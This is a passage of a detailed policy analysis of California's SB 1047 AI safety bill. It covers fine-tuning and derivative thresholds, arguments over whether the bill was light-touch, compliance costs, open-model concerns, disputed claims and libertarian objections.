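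Liability was less straightforward when someone else had changed a developer's model. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that the state could hold developers liable for models that "they directly control". The final text applied that limit to shutdowns and to incident reports about derivatives, but not to the duty to install safeguards. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent covered model derivatives from causing critical harm, even when those derivatives ran on other people's machines.

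Someone who fine-tuned a model took over as developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With fewer operations, the fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

Senator Scott Wiener's office estimated that 10^26 operations would cost over $100 million, or roughly a dollar for every 10^18 operations. At that price, the outcome for three fine-tuners with different budgets would have been:

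| Spending on fine-tuning | Operations | Status of the copy, read literally | Developer responsible for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5 × 10^24 | Neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative | None |
| $15 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | Derivative | The original developer |
| $40 million | 4 × 10^25 | New covered model | The fine-tuner |

The fine-tuner who spends $15 million exceeds the cost limit but uses only half the operations needed to become a developer. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Wiener told critics developers would not be responsible once someone had turned an open model into effectively a different one. He was simplifying, because the change had to be very large. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version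 of Llama 3.1, its open-weight model. A fine-tuner would have needed almost 80 percent of that amount to take over responsibility from the original developer.

Someone who spent $5 million fine-tuning a model plainly had no duties under the bill, but summaries differed on whether anyone else was responsible for the copy. Campus Technology, reporting Wiener's list of amendments, wrote that models were themselves exempt if the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. Thezvi and the Consumer Watchdog article instead said the original developer was responsible. The definition in the enrolled bill fits the exemption better. It included unmodified copies, copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, but fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

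This literal reading leads to odd results. A copy whose safeguards someone had stripped out for a few hundred dollars would have fallen outside the definition, while a copy fine-tuned for $15 million to give better medical advice would have fallen inside it. The original developer's own finished chatbot might also have fallen outside, since companies commonly fine-tune a model before selling it. The case in the middle row of the table would have become impossible as computing got cheaper. Once a dollar bought 3 × 10^18 operations, anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning would also have passed the operations limit. Thezvi expected prices to fall that far by January 2027.

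A court might have looked for another reading, since the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The August text also contained at least one other apparent error. It set penalties for auditors who violated the paragraph about publishing audit reports, which was the developer's job. The intended reference was probably the next paragraph, which banned auditors from misrepresenting their findings.

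Even on the literal reading, if a criminal spent $5 million fine-tuning a model and used it to attack a power grid, the Attorney General could have sued over the original model's part in the attack. The outcome would have depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care before releasing the original, including care to find out how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

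## The case that the bill was light-touch

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, his office's press release on the final Senate vote, Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure that codifies commitments" the largest developers had already made voluntarily. On this view, the bill would change little for a company that had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, except that the company could no longer back out.

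Making such promises legally binding might even help the companies that kept them. Suppose two rivals both promise to spend a month testing each new model. If one secretly skips the tests, it reaches customers a month earlier, which puts the company that kept its promise at a disadvantage. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". Fortune published the article, and Wiener's office facilitated it.

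Supporters also stressed how little the state would decide. Developers would choose their own tests and safeguards, and no official had to approve a model before release. The $100 million minimum for training spending kept most companies out, and the legislature would have had to pass another law to lower it. A startup that spent $20 million on training would not have had to write a protocol or hire an auditor, even if its model outperformed those of larger rivals. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the campaign for the bill described the companies it had in mind as a "small handful".

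### A duty that already existed

The legal argument was that developers already owed the public reasonable care. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, as saying that this duty applied to AI developers "just like everyone else". Ramakrishnan thought the bill mostly clarified the liability they already faced. He thought this was still worth doing, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter people who don't know the law applies to them.

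News reports sometimes made the duty sound stricter than it was. Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, wrote that the bill required companies to "make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm". Taken literally, this means companies had to guarantee that no major harm would occur, which the bill's duty of reasonable care did not require.

The argument that developers already had this duty is strongest once someone has been hurt. Negligence law allows a claim for damages only after an injury, but the bill would have let the Attorney General ask a court to correct a careless safety plan before one occurred. Courts can also be reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a stranger's crime, and the bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent crimes that their models materially enabled. It would therefore have made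 a developer's duty somewhat broader and much clearer than under existing law.

### Have a plan, publish it and follow it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote the most detailed version of the light-touch argument. Commenting on the veto, he summarized most of the bill's required safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it", though he conceded that the bill also required some specific things.

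He thought the bill would mainly add transparency. A negligent developer would probably face ruinous lawsuits after a catastrophe even without the bill. The bill would let outsiders read the developer's plan and test results before any catastrophe, point out weaknesses and put pressure on the company. If that failed and the danger was serious enough, the Attorney General could go to court.

The summary leaves out how good the policy had to be. Mowshowitz joked that Meta could submit a protocol of laughing at safety and technically meet the bill's definition of a protocol, but he added that it would fail the bill's other requirements.

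### Why people who distrust regulation could accept it

Mowshowitz noticed that there were "so many hardcore libertarians" in the debate, including on the bill's side. Many libertarians accept that people should be responsible for harm they carelessly cause others, and the law usually applies that principle by requiring reasonable care. That standard also lets the company choose its precautions, as libertarians usually prefer.

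The alternatives he considered were less attractive to them. One was a government checklist of tests. If researchers discovered a new way to defeat a model's safeguards, a company working from a checklist might have to keep running outdated tests until officials revised the list. Under a reasonable care standard, the company could change its tests right away, and might be negligent if it didn't. Another was strict liability, which would make a company liable for harm even if it had been careful. He also contrasted the bill with nuclear safety rules, which in his view require a plant to be as safe as it reasonably can be, regardless of cost.

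Other AI bills in the same session would have required more. AB 3211, a bill on watermarking AI-generated content, would have given companies 24 hours to report certain problems, while SB 1047 allowed 72 hours for potentially far more serious ones. Rules about particular uses of AI could also affect many more businesses. A bakery that used a chatbot to answer customers would have had no duties under SB 1047, which placed them on the model's developer. Mowshowitz expected use-based rules to give such businesses a growing list of things their AI must and must not do.

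He also made the political argument that if an AI model caused a disaster while no safety law existed, legislators would rush to write one that opponents of SB 1047 would like much less. This is plausible but weaker than the argument from common law. It could justify almost any moderate bill passed before a crisis, and SB 1047 would not have stopped a frightened legislature from adding harsher rules.

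In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled seeing claims on Twitter that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI. He credited Mowshowitz's closer reading with showing that it was "actually a pretty good bill" that people had misrepresented. He was writing about the spring version, which still covered cheaper models of similar ability and required developers to follow state guidance. If he accepted that version, the August text should have been easier to accept.

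### The scientists and the companies' employees

Several of the best-known AI researchers supported the bill, but they did not all describe it the same way. Bengio called it a "bare minimum" and said its requirements were light and deliberately not prescriptive, since developers would assess their own risks. In the same article he wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework" and compared AI to pharmaceuticals, aerospace and food safety. These statements are compatible because outsiders would have seen and audited the companies' work under the bill. But regulators in those industries do far more than read companies' plans, and the comparison suggests he saw the bill as a beginning.

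Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google and shared the Turing Award with Bengio, called the bill's approach "very sensible" in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. He also said it was critical to have "legislation with real teeth". The same release quoted Wiener praising the bill's light touch. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, also supported the bill and noted that this went against the company's official position. His *In Support of SB 1047* listed Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, as another supporter.

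The scientists' expertise gives weight to their view that future models could be dangerous, but it is less relevant to whether a company could comply cheaply, which depends on staff, lawyers and release schedules.

The companies' own employees had more relevant experience on that question. On September 9, 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Axios' *Exclusive: Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the number at around 120, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories believed the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. The bill's whistleblower protections would have covered people like them. A month earlier, a researcher at a top company had told The Nation (2024) that colleagues working on safety seemed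 "broadly supportive" of the bill.

The signatories' support for making testing a legal duty is significant because they knew how these companies tested their models. But they were a small minority of the companies' thousands of employees, and some had already left. Safety researchers may also favor laws that make their own work harder to cut.

*SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced the sponsors' list of a wider coalition of supporters. The list included more than 70 academic researchers, several large unions, and startups that built or used AI, such as Imbue, Magic.dev and Notion. The startups' support is evidence against the claim that all small companies feared the bill, though supporting it was easy for a startup that had no plans to train a model costing $100 million.

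### What compliance might have cost

Supporters who called the bill light rarely estimated what compliance would cost. Mowshowitz thought the annual audit was the first requirement that someone could reasonably call an extra cost. He presumed that a company spending $100 million on a model could easily afford one, but he gave no figure and said that auditing was outside his expertise. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that fees for the Frontier Model Division and the need to implement guidance from several sources would make compliance with an earlier version "expensive and time consuming". The final text dropped the fees and required developers only to consider the guidance.

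A commenter on Astral Codex Ten estimated that compliance might take one or two extra employees at OpenAI, or perhaps none, since the company already did most of the work. The commenter was replying to a complaint that supporters wanted to police AI without weighing costs and benefits.

This was only a guess. If an employee costs $1 million a year in salary, stock and overhead, two would cost $2 million, or 2 percent of a $100 million training run. A less generous guess of ten employees and a $5 million audit gives $15 million a year, or 15 percent. The same amount would be only 1.5 percent of a $1 billion run, so the burden would have been proportionally heaviest for companies just above the threshold.

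Delaying a model's release could have cost a company more than compliance staff. If a model stays competitive for a year, each month spent waiting for tests uses up a twelfth of that time, or about $8 million of a $100 million investment. The bill set no waiting period, though, and a company that already tested its models thoroughly might have lost no time. A company that had skimped on testing would have lost more, which was partly the bill's purpose.

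### How far the label fits

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who supported the bill, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's requirement that companies run clinical trials before releasing a drug. Drug approval is a form of licensing, because the manufacturer must submit its trial results and the agency can block the sale. Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged its own test results, and its first statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after the model went into use. If the state disagreed, it would have had to prove its case in court.

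Tegmark's comparison to the FDA therefore fits the requirement to test before release but not the power to refuse permission. But his own organization, the Future of Life Institute, later described the bill in terms few people would use for the FDA. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, said that the bill "simply aimed to hold the largest AI companies accountable".

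The light-touch label is hardest to defend if it means the bill only required disclosure. Under a pure disclosure law, a company could announce that it did no safety testing and carry on. SB 1047 would have required the company to test, install safeguards and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Auditors would have had to follow binding state rules. In a June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the requirements were not onerous, but also praised them as "a strong framework for effective oversight".

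Wiener's claim that the bill codified existing commitments was also only partly true. The largest companies had promised to write safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities. They had not promised to let California write the rules for their audits, or to pay uncapped damages if their precautions proved negligent. The bill was light in that it covered few companies and prescribed little about their methods, but the possible consequences for a company that failed to meet its requirements were heavier.

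### The charge that the bill was too weak

Some supporters thought the August amendments had made the bill too light. Marcus wrote that they "broke my heart". He quoted the technology ethicist Carissa Véliz's list of what the bill had lost: lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, the new state agency, certification under penalty of perjury, and the standard of reasonable assurance. The list overstated the damage in one respect, because the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction before any harm. But large penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. Mowshowitz, who considered the result the best light-touch bill anyone was likely to get, called this change "rather scary" when the harm might be a catastrophe. The Nation reported on the day Wiener announced the amendments that he had been reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement.

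Marcus doubted that the reasonable care standard would restrain companies worth billions or trillions of dollars. Their lawyers could argue over its meaning for years, and their executives might decide to take the risk and deal with the lawsuits later. The bill's penalties were too small to rule that out, so much would have depended on whether the state could win damages.

Marcus also found the bill too narrow. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed it, had complained that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Wiener replied that it was one of many AI bills before the legislature and that he had supported several of the others. Marcus accepted this but worried that legislators would pass SB 1047 and think they had dealt with AI.

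Even so, he wanted Newsom to sign it. He thought the bill would be worthwhile if it made even one company take safety more seriously, and that its emphasis on internal investigations could help prevent another Ford Pinto, the 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. He also expected it to make regulation seem normal. Once people saw that innovation continued and no major company left California, he thought, the remaining work on AI law could begin. A company that shared this expectation and feared the laws that might come next had reason to oppose even a light bill.

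## The case that it was heavy regulation: companies, startups and open-model developers

Most of the opponents' letters were about what SB 1047 itself would do to developers and to the people who rely on their models. Opponents seldom gave fear of later laws as their reason. Many of the letters date from between May and mid-August 2024, when the text was still changing, so a complaint that was fair at the time might not have applied to the bill that Newsom received.

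The largest companies joined the public argument late, mostly leaving it to trade associations until June, according to *Big Tech and the little guy*, a Politico newsletter (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Google then told legislators that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, and Meta sent its own letter on June 25.

### No settled way to comply

The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objecting to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for, and that companies and governments were still deciding which ones to use. Suppose a developer in 2024 asked a new model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus, and the model answered 60 correctly. The developer would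 have had no accepted standard for judging whether 60 was too many, or whether these were the right questions.

*California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, an article from the AI researcher Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI, raised a similar problem with the bill's security requirement. The bill required protections that were "appropriate in light of the risks", even against sophisticated attackers, but leading researchers disagreed about what would be appropriate. The article mentions the perjury clause, so it was about a version from before August 15, but the final text kept a similar security requirement.

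The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) set out the legal argument at length in a letter to Wiener on August 2. The July text defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it did not mean. Courts might eventually clarify the phrase, but the firm expected developers to hold back in the meantime. It argued that auditors would also lack standard measures of AI safety, and that executives who had to swear to a model's risks would have their lawyers list every conceivable danger, making the filings less useful. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that analysts made worse decisions as disclosures grew past a certain point.

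Andreessen Horowitz also disputed the claim that developers already faced the same liability. Software companies usually have contracts with their users, and California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have a contract. This only slightly weakens the argument that the bill merely restated existing law, because most victims of an engineered virus or a blackout would have no contract with the developer.

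Wiener told people who wanted to wait for better standards that they would wait forever. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he pointed to draft guidance on dangerous models that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in July. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* added that developers were already evaluating their models, and that these evaluations should not be optional.

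Two weeks after the Andreessen Horowitz letter, Wiener replaced the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care." Brookings thought this would make the law more certain, because courts have applied reasonable care for hundreds of years. But under those precedents, whether someone took reasonable care still depends on what careful people in the same field do. Only a few companies had ever trained a frontier model, so a judge would have far less conduct to compare than in a case about driving.

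The final text helped developers somewhat by making their rivals' protocols public and relevant in court. But annual audits would have started in 2026, while the state had until January 2027 to write the rules for them, so the first auditors might have had no rules to follow. A company could have made an honest effort and still not known whether a court would find it sufficient. Companies already faced that uncertainty under ordinary negligence law, but only once someone had been hurt.

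### Responsibility for other people's misuse

Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quoted a June letter signed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups. The signatories argued that responsibility for misuse should rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Sherman, writing for Meta, argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent. He wrote that this would discourage them from releasing open models and could leave only a handful on the market.

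Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* compared this dispute to one from the 1990s, when people sued online services over what users had posted. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects the services from most such lawsuits. Platformer thought AI companies would love similar protection. But the comparison is limited, because a libel victim can usually sue the author for damages, while few people who might misuse an AI model could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

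In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in Fortune on August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that developers would have to answer for misuse that nobody could fully predict (Li, 2024). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Ng wanted legislators to focus instead on particular abuses, such as deepfake pornography.

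The trade associations made more specific objections. In a May letter, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) complained that the bill "almost exclusively focuses on developer liability". It thought the bill failed to account for the other companies that adapt a model, build products on it and sell them. The June amendments made companies responsible for models they had fine-tuned on a very large scale. But a company that only built an app on someone else's model still had no duties under the final text.

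Gary Marcus's *Dear Fei-Fei* answered Li by pointing out that developers only had to take reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not eliminate the risk. A developer would therefore not have been liable for every crime someone committed with its model.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who co-founded Creative Commons, argued instead that the bill would make open models safer and more popular, because people who built on them would be less likely to cause harm and be sued for it. A hospital, for example, might prefer an open model whose developer had tested it thoroughly. Lessig had spent much of his career making it easier for people to share their work, so he was unlikely to support a law against open models. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) also accused powerful companies of trying to kill the bill while claiming to support AI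 safety.

His argument gives a reason more people might want to use open models, but Meta objected that companies would stop supplying them. A company that sells access to a closed model can notice when a customer asks about nerve agents and close the account. A company that publishes its weights can't do either and may earn nothing from the people who download them, so it has less reason to accept even a small legal risk.

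Brookings conceded that a jury might find it careless to publish a model with dangerous capabilities. It noted that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer would therefore have had to consider what its model could do without safeguards. If the model could then materially help someone build a weapon, reasonable care would probably have meant keeping the weights private. Otherwise, the developer could publish it.

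This would have restricted open release, but much more narrowly than LeCun described. For his prediction to come true, developers would also have had to withhold models they believed were safe, because they didn't trust a court to agree. Some probably would have. In a letter on August 8, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) said they shared the goal of responsible development but worried that the bill would harm the open-source community. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group, so this worry was not limited to companies with expensive models to protect.

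### Startups and researchers who build on open models

Most startups could not have afforded to train a covered model, but many used models that larger companies had trained. Understanding AI reported that critics feared Meta and others would stop publishing weights, which would especially hurt these startups. They would have to pay for access to a closed model or use an older open one.

Andreessen Horowitz described another way the bill could hurt companies it did not regulate. If the Attorney General persuaded a court to shut down a model, every startup that had built a product on it might lose access overnight. The August amendments did not rule this out. The firm also expected legal costs to burden startups more than big companies, because big companies employ lawyers and startups spend most of their money on computing.

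Li was also worried about universities. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) quoted her asking how universities would train the next generation of AI leaders without access to the proper models and data. The bill's public computing cluster, CalCompute, was supposed to help university researchers, but the plan had shrunk by August. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a group of opponents complained that the final bill offered a "mere feasibility study".

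On July 1, Wiener (2024) answered the two investors in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train and that he strongly supported open-source development. In August he added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported his view that the bill would encourage the original developers to reduce risks without unduly burdening people who built on their models.

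The $10 million minimum protected startups from becoming responsible for models they had modified, but it gave Meta no more reason to publish its models. The objection that the bill would indirectly harm startups therefore depends almost entirely on how cautious the original developers would have been. If they had kept releasing models, most startups would barely have noticed the law.

### Lofgren's letter on evidence and companies leaving

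Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7. Her support for the whistleblower protections and CalCompute made her harder to dismiss as an opponent of all regulation. By contrast, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the whistleblower protections, even in lengthy letters.

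Lofgren argued in the letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating dangerous weapons. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models. She also cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. She thought the legislature should set the bill aside for further study.

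Wiener replied on August 11 that the developers themselves took the danger seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic had identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

Lofgren was asking for evidence of harm, while Wiener was citing experts' expectations about models that did not exist yet. Platformer, which sympathized with Lofgren, wrote that current models had shown no risk of catastrophic harm. But the bill would have covered only models larger than any then available to the public, and the safety of existing models did not show whether larger ones would be safe. Testing the new models would have provided some of the evidence she wanted. If the tests found nothing and nobody was harmed, developers would have paid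 no damages, but they would still have paid for the tests, audits and lawyers, and users would still have lost any models that nervous companies withheld.

Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. She cited Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe. The day before Lofgren's warning, the National Venture Capital Association had similarly warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could harm California's economy.

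Wiener said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever the company was based, as the state's data privacy law did. If he was right, moving a company's headquarters would have achieved little. Opponents had predicted that the privacy law would drive companies away too, and he thought the tech industry's continued strength had proved them wrong. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not limit the bill to developers that did business in the state. The firm thought this made the bill vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it benefits the state.

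Withholding a model from Californians would have been a surer way to avoid the bill, but the developer would have lost customers in what Wiener called the world's fifth-largest economy. The European examples show that large companies will sometimes make that choice, though not that an AI safety law would cause it. Andreessen Horowitz also mentioned that Apple held back AI features in Europe, but according to the news story it cited, the reason was the European Union's "big tech law", which regulates competition.

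The firm's evidence that companies were already leaving has the same weakness. It named Tesla and HP, though the news story it cited for HP was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company. Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise had announced their moves to Texas by 2021, long before SB 1047. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Bay Area companies had raised more than $27 billion the previous year, over half of the world's venture funding for AI startups. Investors and engineers had strong reasons to stay near one another, and annual audits alone probably would not have dispersed them, though Newsom's veto left this untested.

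### Claims that misread the bill

Some opponents described requirements that the bill did not contain. Others described an earlier draft accurately or almost accurately, but readers who saw their letters in September could easily have thought the problem was still in the bill.

| Claim | Who made it | What the text required then | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Y Combinator, June | Sworn filings, but perjury required a deliberate lie | False |
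| Developers had to predict every possible use | Li, August 6 | Reasonable assurance against critical harm | False |
| Anyone who modified a covered model became subject to the law | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Duties only for fine-tuners above 3 × 10^25 operations | False |
| Developers had to be able to shut down models they had released | Li and Andreessen Horowitz, August | Unclear wording | Fair until August 15 |
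| Developers had to adhere to federal guidance that did not exist | Lofgren, August 7 | A duty to consider guidance | Fair about the spring text only |

The claim about jail probably frightened founders the most. Perjury requires proof of a deliberate lie, and Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge it at all. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers made the claim more carefully. They accepted that perjury required willful conduct, but worried that executives would have to swear to judgments about unlikely risks and might be prosecuted for leaving one out. It was reasonable to worry that an ambitious prosecutor might do this, but Wiener resolved the concern by dropping the perjury clause.

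Claims about small businesses continued after the amendments. On August 22, the California chapter of the National Association of Women Business Owners, NAWBO-CA (2024), told the Assembly that the bill would put women "who use AI at risk" of violating certification requirements. Those requirements did not apply to people who only used AI, such as a shop owner who wrote advertisements with a chatbot.

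Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill covered startups, pointing out that at least three existing models had exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But those models had used that much computing for their original training, and the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for original training was 10^26 operations, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had reached it.

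The firm was right that this would soon change. It cited an estimate that developers were using 4.1 times as much training compute each year. At that rate, a successor to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would exceed 10^26 within a year. But the bill would cover that successor only if its training also cost more than $100 million. The firm said many AI startups had raised more than that, but a startup's funding also has to pay for salaries, data and failed experiments, while the bill counted only the cost of the computing used to train one model.

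Still, the bill had no exemption for startups. A startup that raised $1 billion and spent $150 million of it on a single training run would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener said that the bill did not cover startups, but that was true of most startups only because they could not afford such a training run.

Unclear drafting was partly to blame for the argument over the "kill switch". The AI Alliance, which represents companies and research institutions that favor open AI, responded to an early draft in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, asking how a shutdown could work once someone had downloaded the model. Wiener told the two investors in July that the June amendment had made the rule "crystal clear". That overstated the change, because the amendment had narrowed the rule only for derivatives. Brookings considered the text ambiguous, and the August amendments corrected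 it.

Lofgren also worried that entrepreneurs would not build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. But a company that runs a closed model on its own computers can already switch it off, so the shutdown rule would have added little to this risk for its customers. The final version of the rule did not apply to open models that had left the developer's control.

Supporters also made mistakes. Wiener said in his July letter that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs", but the July text allowed penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Brookings, in correcting the opponents, wrote that under the final bill the state could sue only when critical harm had occurred or was imminent, but the final text allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction sooner. *Setting the Record Straight*, the supporters'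 reply to Lofgren's point about guidance, correctly said that developers did not have to follow NIST's recommendations. However, it described the recommendations as already released, when Wiener had acknowledged that they were still a draft.

### The objections that still applied

Better drafting dealt with the fears about perjury, shutdown and small fine-tuning projects, but it could not give developers of open models the assurance they wanted. A law that makes developers take care over what other people do with their models will affect whether they release those models openly. In August, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) accepted that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith but said that the bill still regulated "model development instead of misuse".

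The lack of settled safety standards was a more temporary problem. Companies would gradually have learned what was expected of them from published protocols, audits and a few court decisions, though the first to comply would have faced most of the uncertainty. A closed developer that already tested its models could have tolerated this, but an open developer had more to lose from a mistake because it could not withdraw a model after releasing it.

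## The libertarian and free-market objection

A smaller group of critics objected to SB 1047 on principle. The most detailed objections came from Dean W. Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. The group also included Adam Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute, writers for the libertarian magazine Reason, and Brian Chau, who ran the Alliance for the Future.

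These writers generally preferred to let injured people sue rather than make rules in advance. The day after the veto, R Street's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism* called the combination of targeted regulation and tort liability "superior". SB 1047 also relied heavily on lawsuits, and in early 2025 Ball himself described it as "a tort liability bill" in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

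Libertarian and free-market critics opposed SB 1047, even though it used the standard of care from liability law, because they thought of liability as a general rule that courts apply to everyone after someone gets hurt. The bill turned that standard into a set of duties for one technology. Those duties would begin before any harm occurred, and an elected official would enforce them.

### Punishing misuse instead of regulating the tool

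Ball's first essay on the bill, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, appeared in Hyperdimensional in February 2024. He argued that Apple could never guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would not cause substantial harm, since every cybercrime requires a computer. He added that the harms the bill listed were already crimes and that governments already spent heavily on policing them.

Dean Ball illustrated the problem with GPT-4, which was given a prompt in broken English, supposedly from the IT director of a wastewater treatment plant who needed employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email. A hacker would only have had to add a malicious link and fake the sender's address, and nothing in the request revealed its purpose. Ball doubted that any developer could rule out this kind of misuse before training a model. In April, he complained in Marginal Revolution's *Dean Ball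 on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) that developers would have to "guarantee" the safety of a general-purpose tool. Reason Foundation's *Why California’s AI bill could hurt more than it helps* made the moral argument that responsibility belongs to the person who does wrong.

The final text met much of this objection. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Ball's phishing email would probably not have made a developer responsible for an attack on the plant, because a cyberattack counted as a critical harm only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The MacBook comparison also works better for some crimes than others. A model that coached a novice through making a virus would supply expertise, which a hacker's computer does not. In August, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill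 SB 1047*, Nathan Calvin said he sympathized with holding only users responsible in the case of email or social media, but he thought there was "a very real chance" that advanced AI was different.

R Street wanted regulators to look at what AI does in a particular setting, and pointed to the federal regulators of aviation, medicines and road vehicles, which already did so. These are awkward examples for an argument against heavy rules, because a company needs the government's approval before it can sell a new drug or put a new airliner into service, which is more than SB 1047 would have required of an AI developer. R Street conceded that such agencies might sometimes regulate too aggressively, but preferred them because each one's authority is limited to its own industry.

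Ball was warier of rules for particular uses. In *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast from the legal site Lawfare, he discussed what should replace the bill and distinguished between regulating use and regulating conduct. Regulating use, he argued, would mean assuming that dentists, builders and plumbers each needed new AI laws. Regulating conduct would mean starting from existing law and adding to it only when experience exposed a gap, as it had in states where victims of malicious deepfakes had little protection. He had told The Cognitive Revolution in August that some other California bills were worse than SB 1047. He said one of them, AB 2930, would have made an electrician write an impact study before using AI to draft bids.

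Ball's approach depends on learning from harm after it occurs. That works for deepfakes, because each one hurts a limited number of people and legislators can respond before the next, but it is much less reassuring for a pandemic.

### Duties that begin before any harm

Free-market critics objected to the government restricting the development of AI before anyone had misused it. Their objection resembles the one to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. R Street said the bill treated "the very act of creating powerful computational systems as inherently risky".

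The February version of the bill did restrain developers in this way. A developer that could not make a positive safety determination could not start training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to implement every piece of covered guidance first, a process Ball thought might take months or years. The final text did not forbid training. It required companies to take certain steps before training, but they needed nobody's approval for those steps. The remaining restraint was a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the state would have had to persuade a judge to enforce it.

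Ball recognized the improvement but still objected. In the August discussion, he said that people could normally write software and release it without asking anyone, and that it was hard to sue them successfully over a bug. SB 1047 attacked these freedoms only "lightly", but he compared the change to being a little bit pregnant. He argued that a legislature entered a different policy regime once it accepted that it could regulate models themselves, and he wanted strong evidence of danger before that step.

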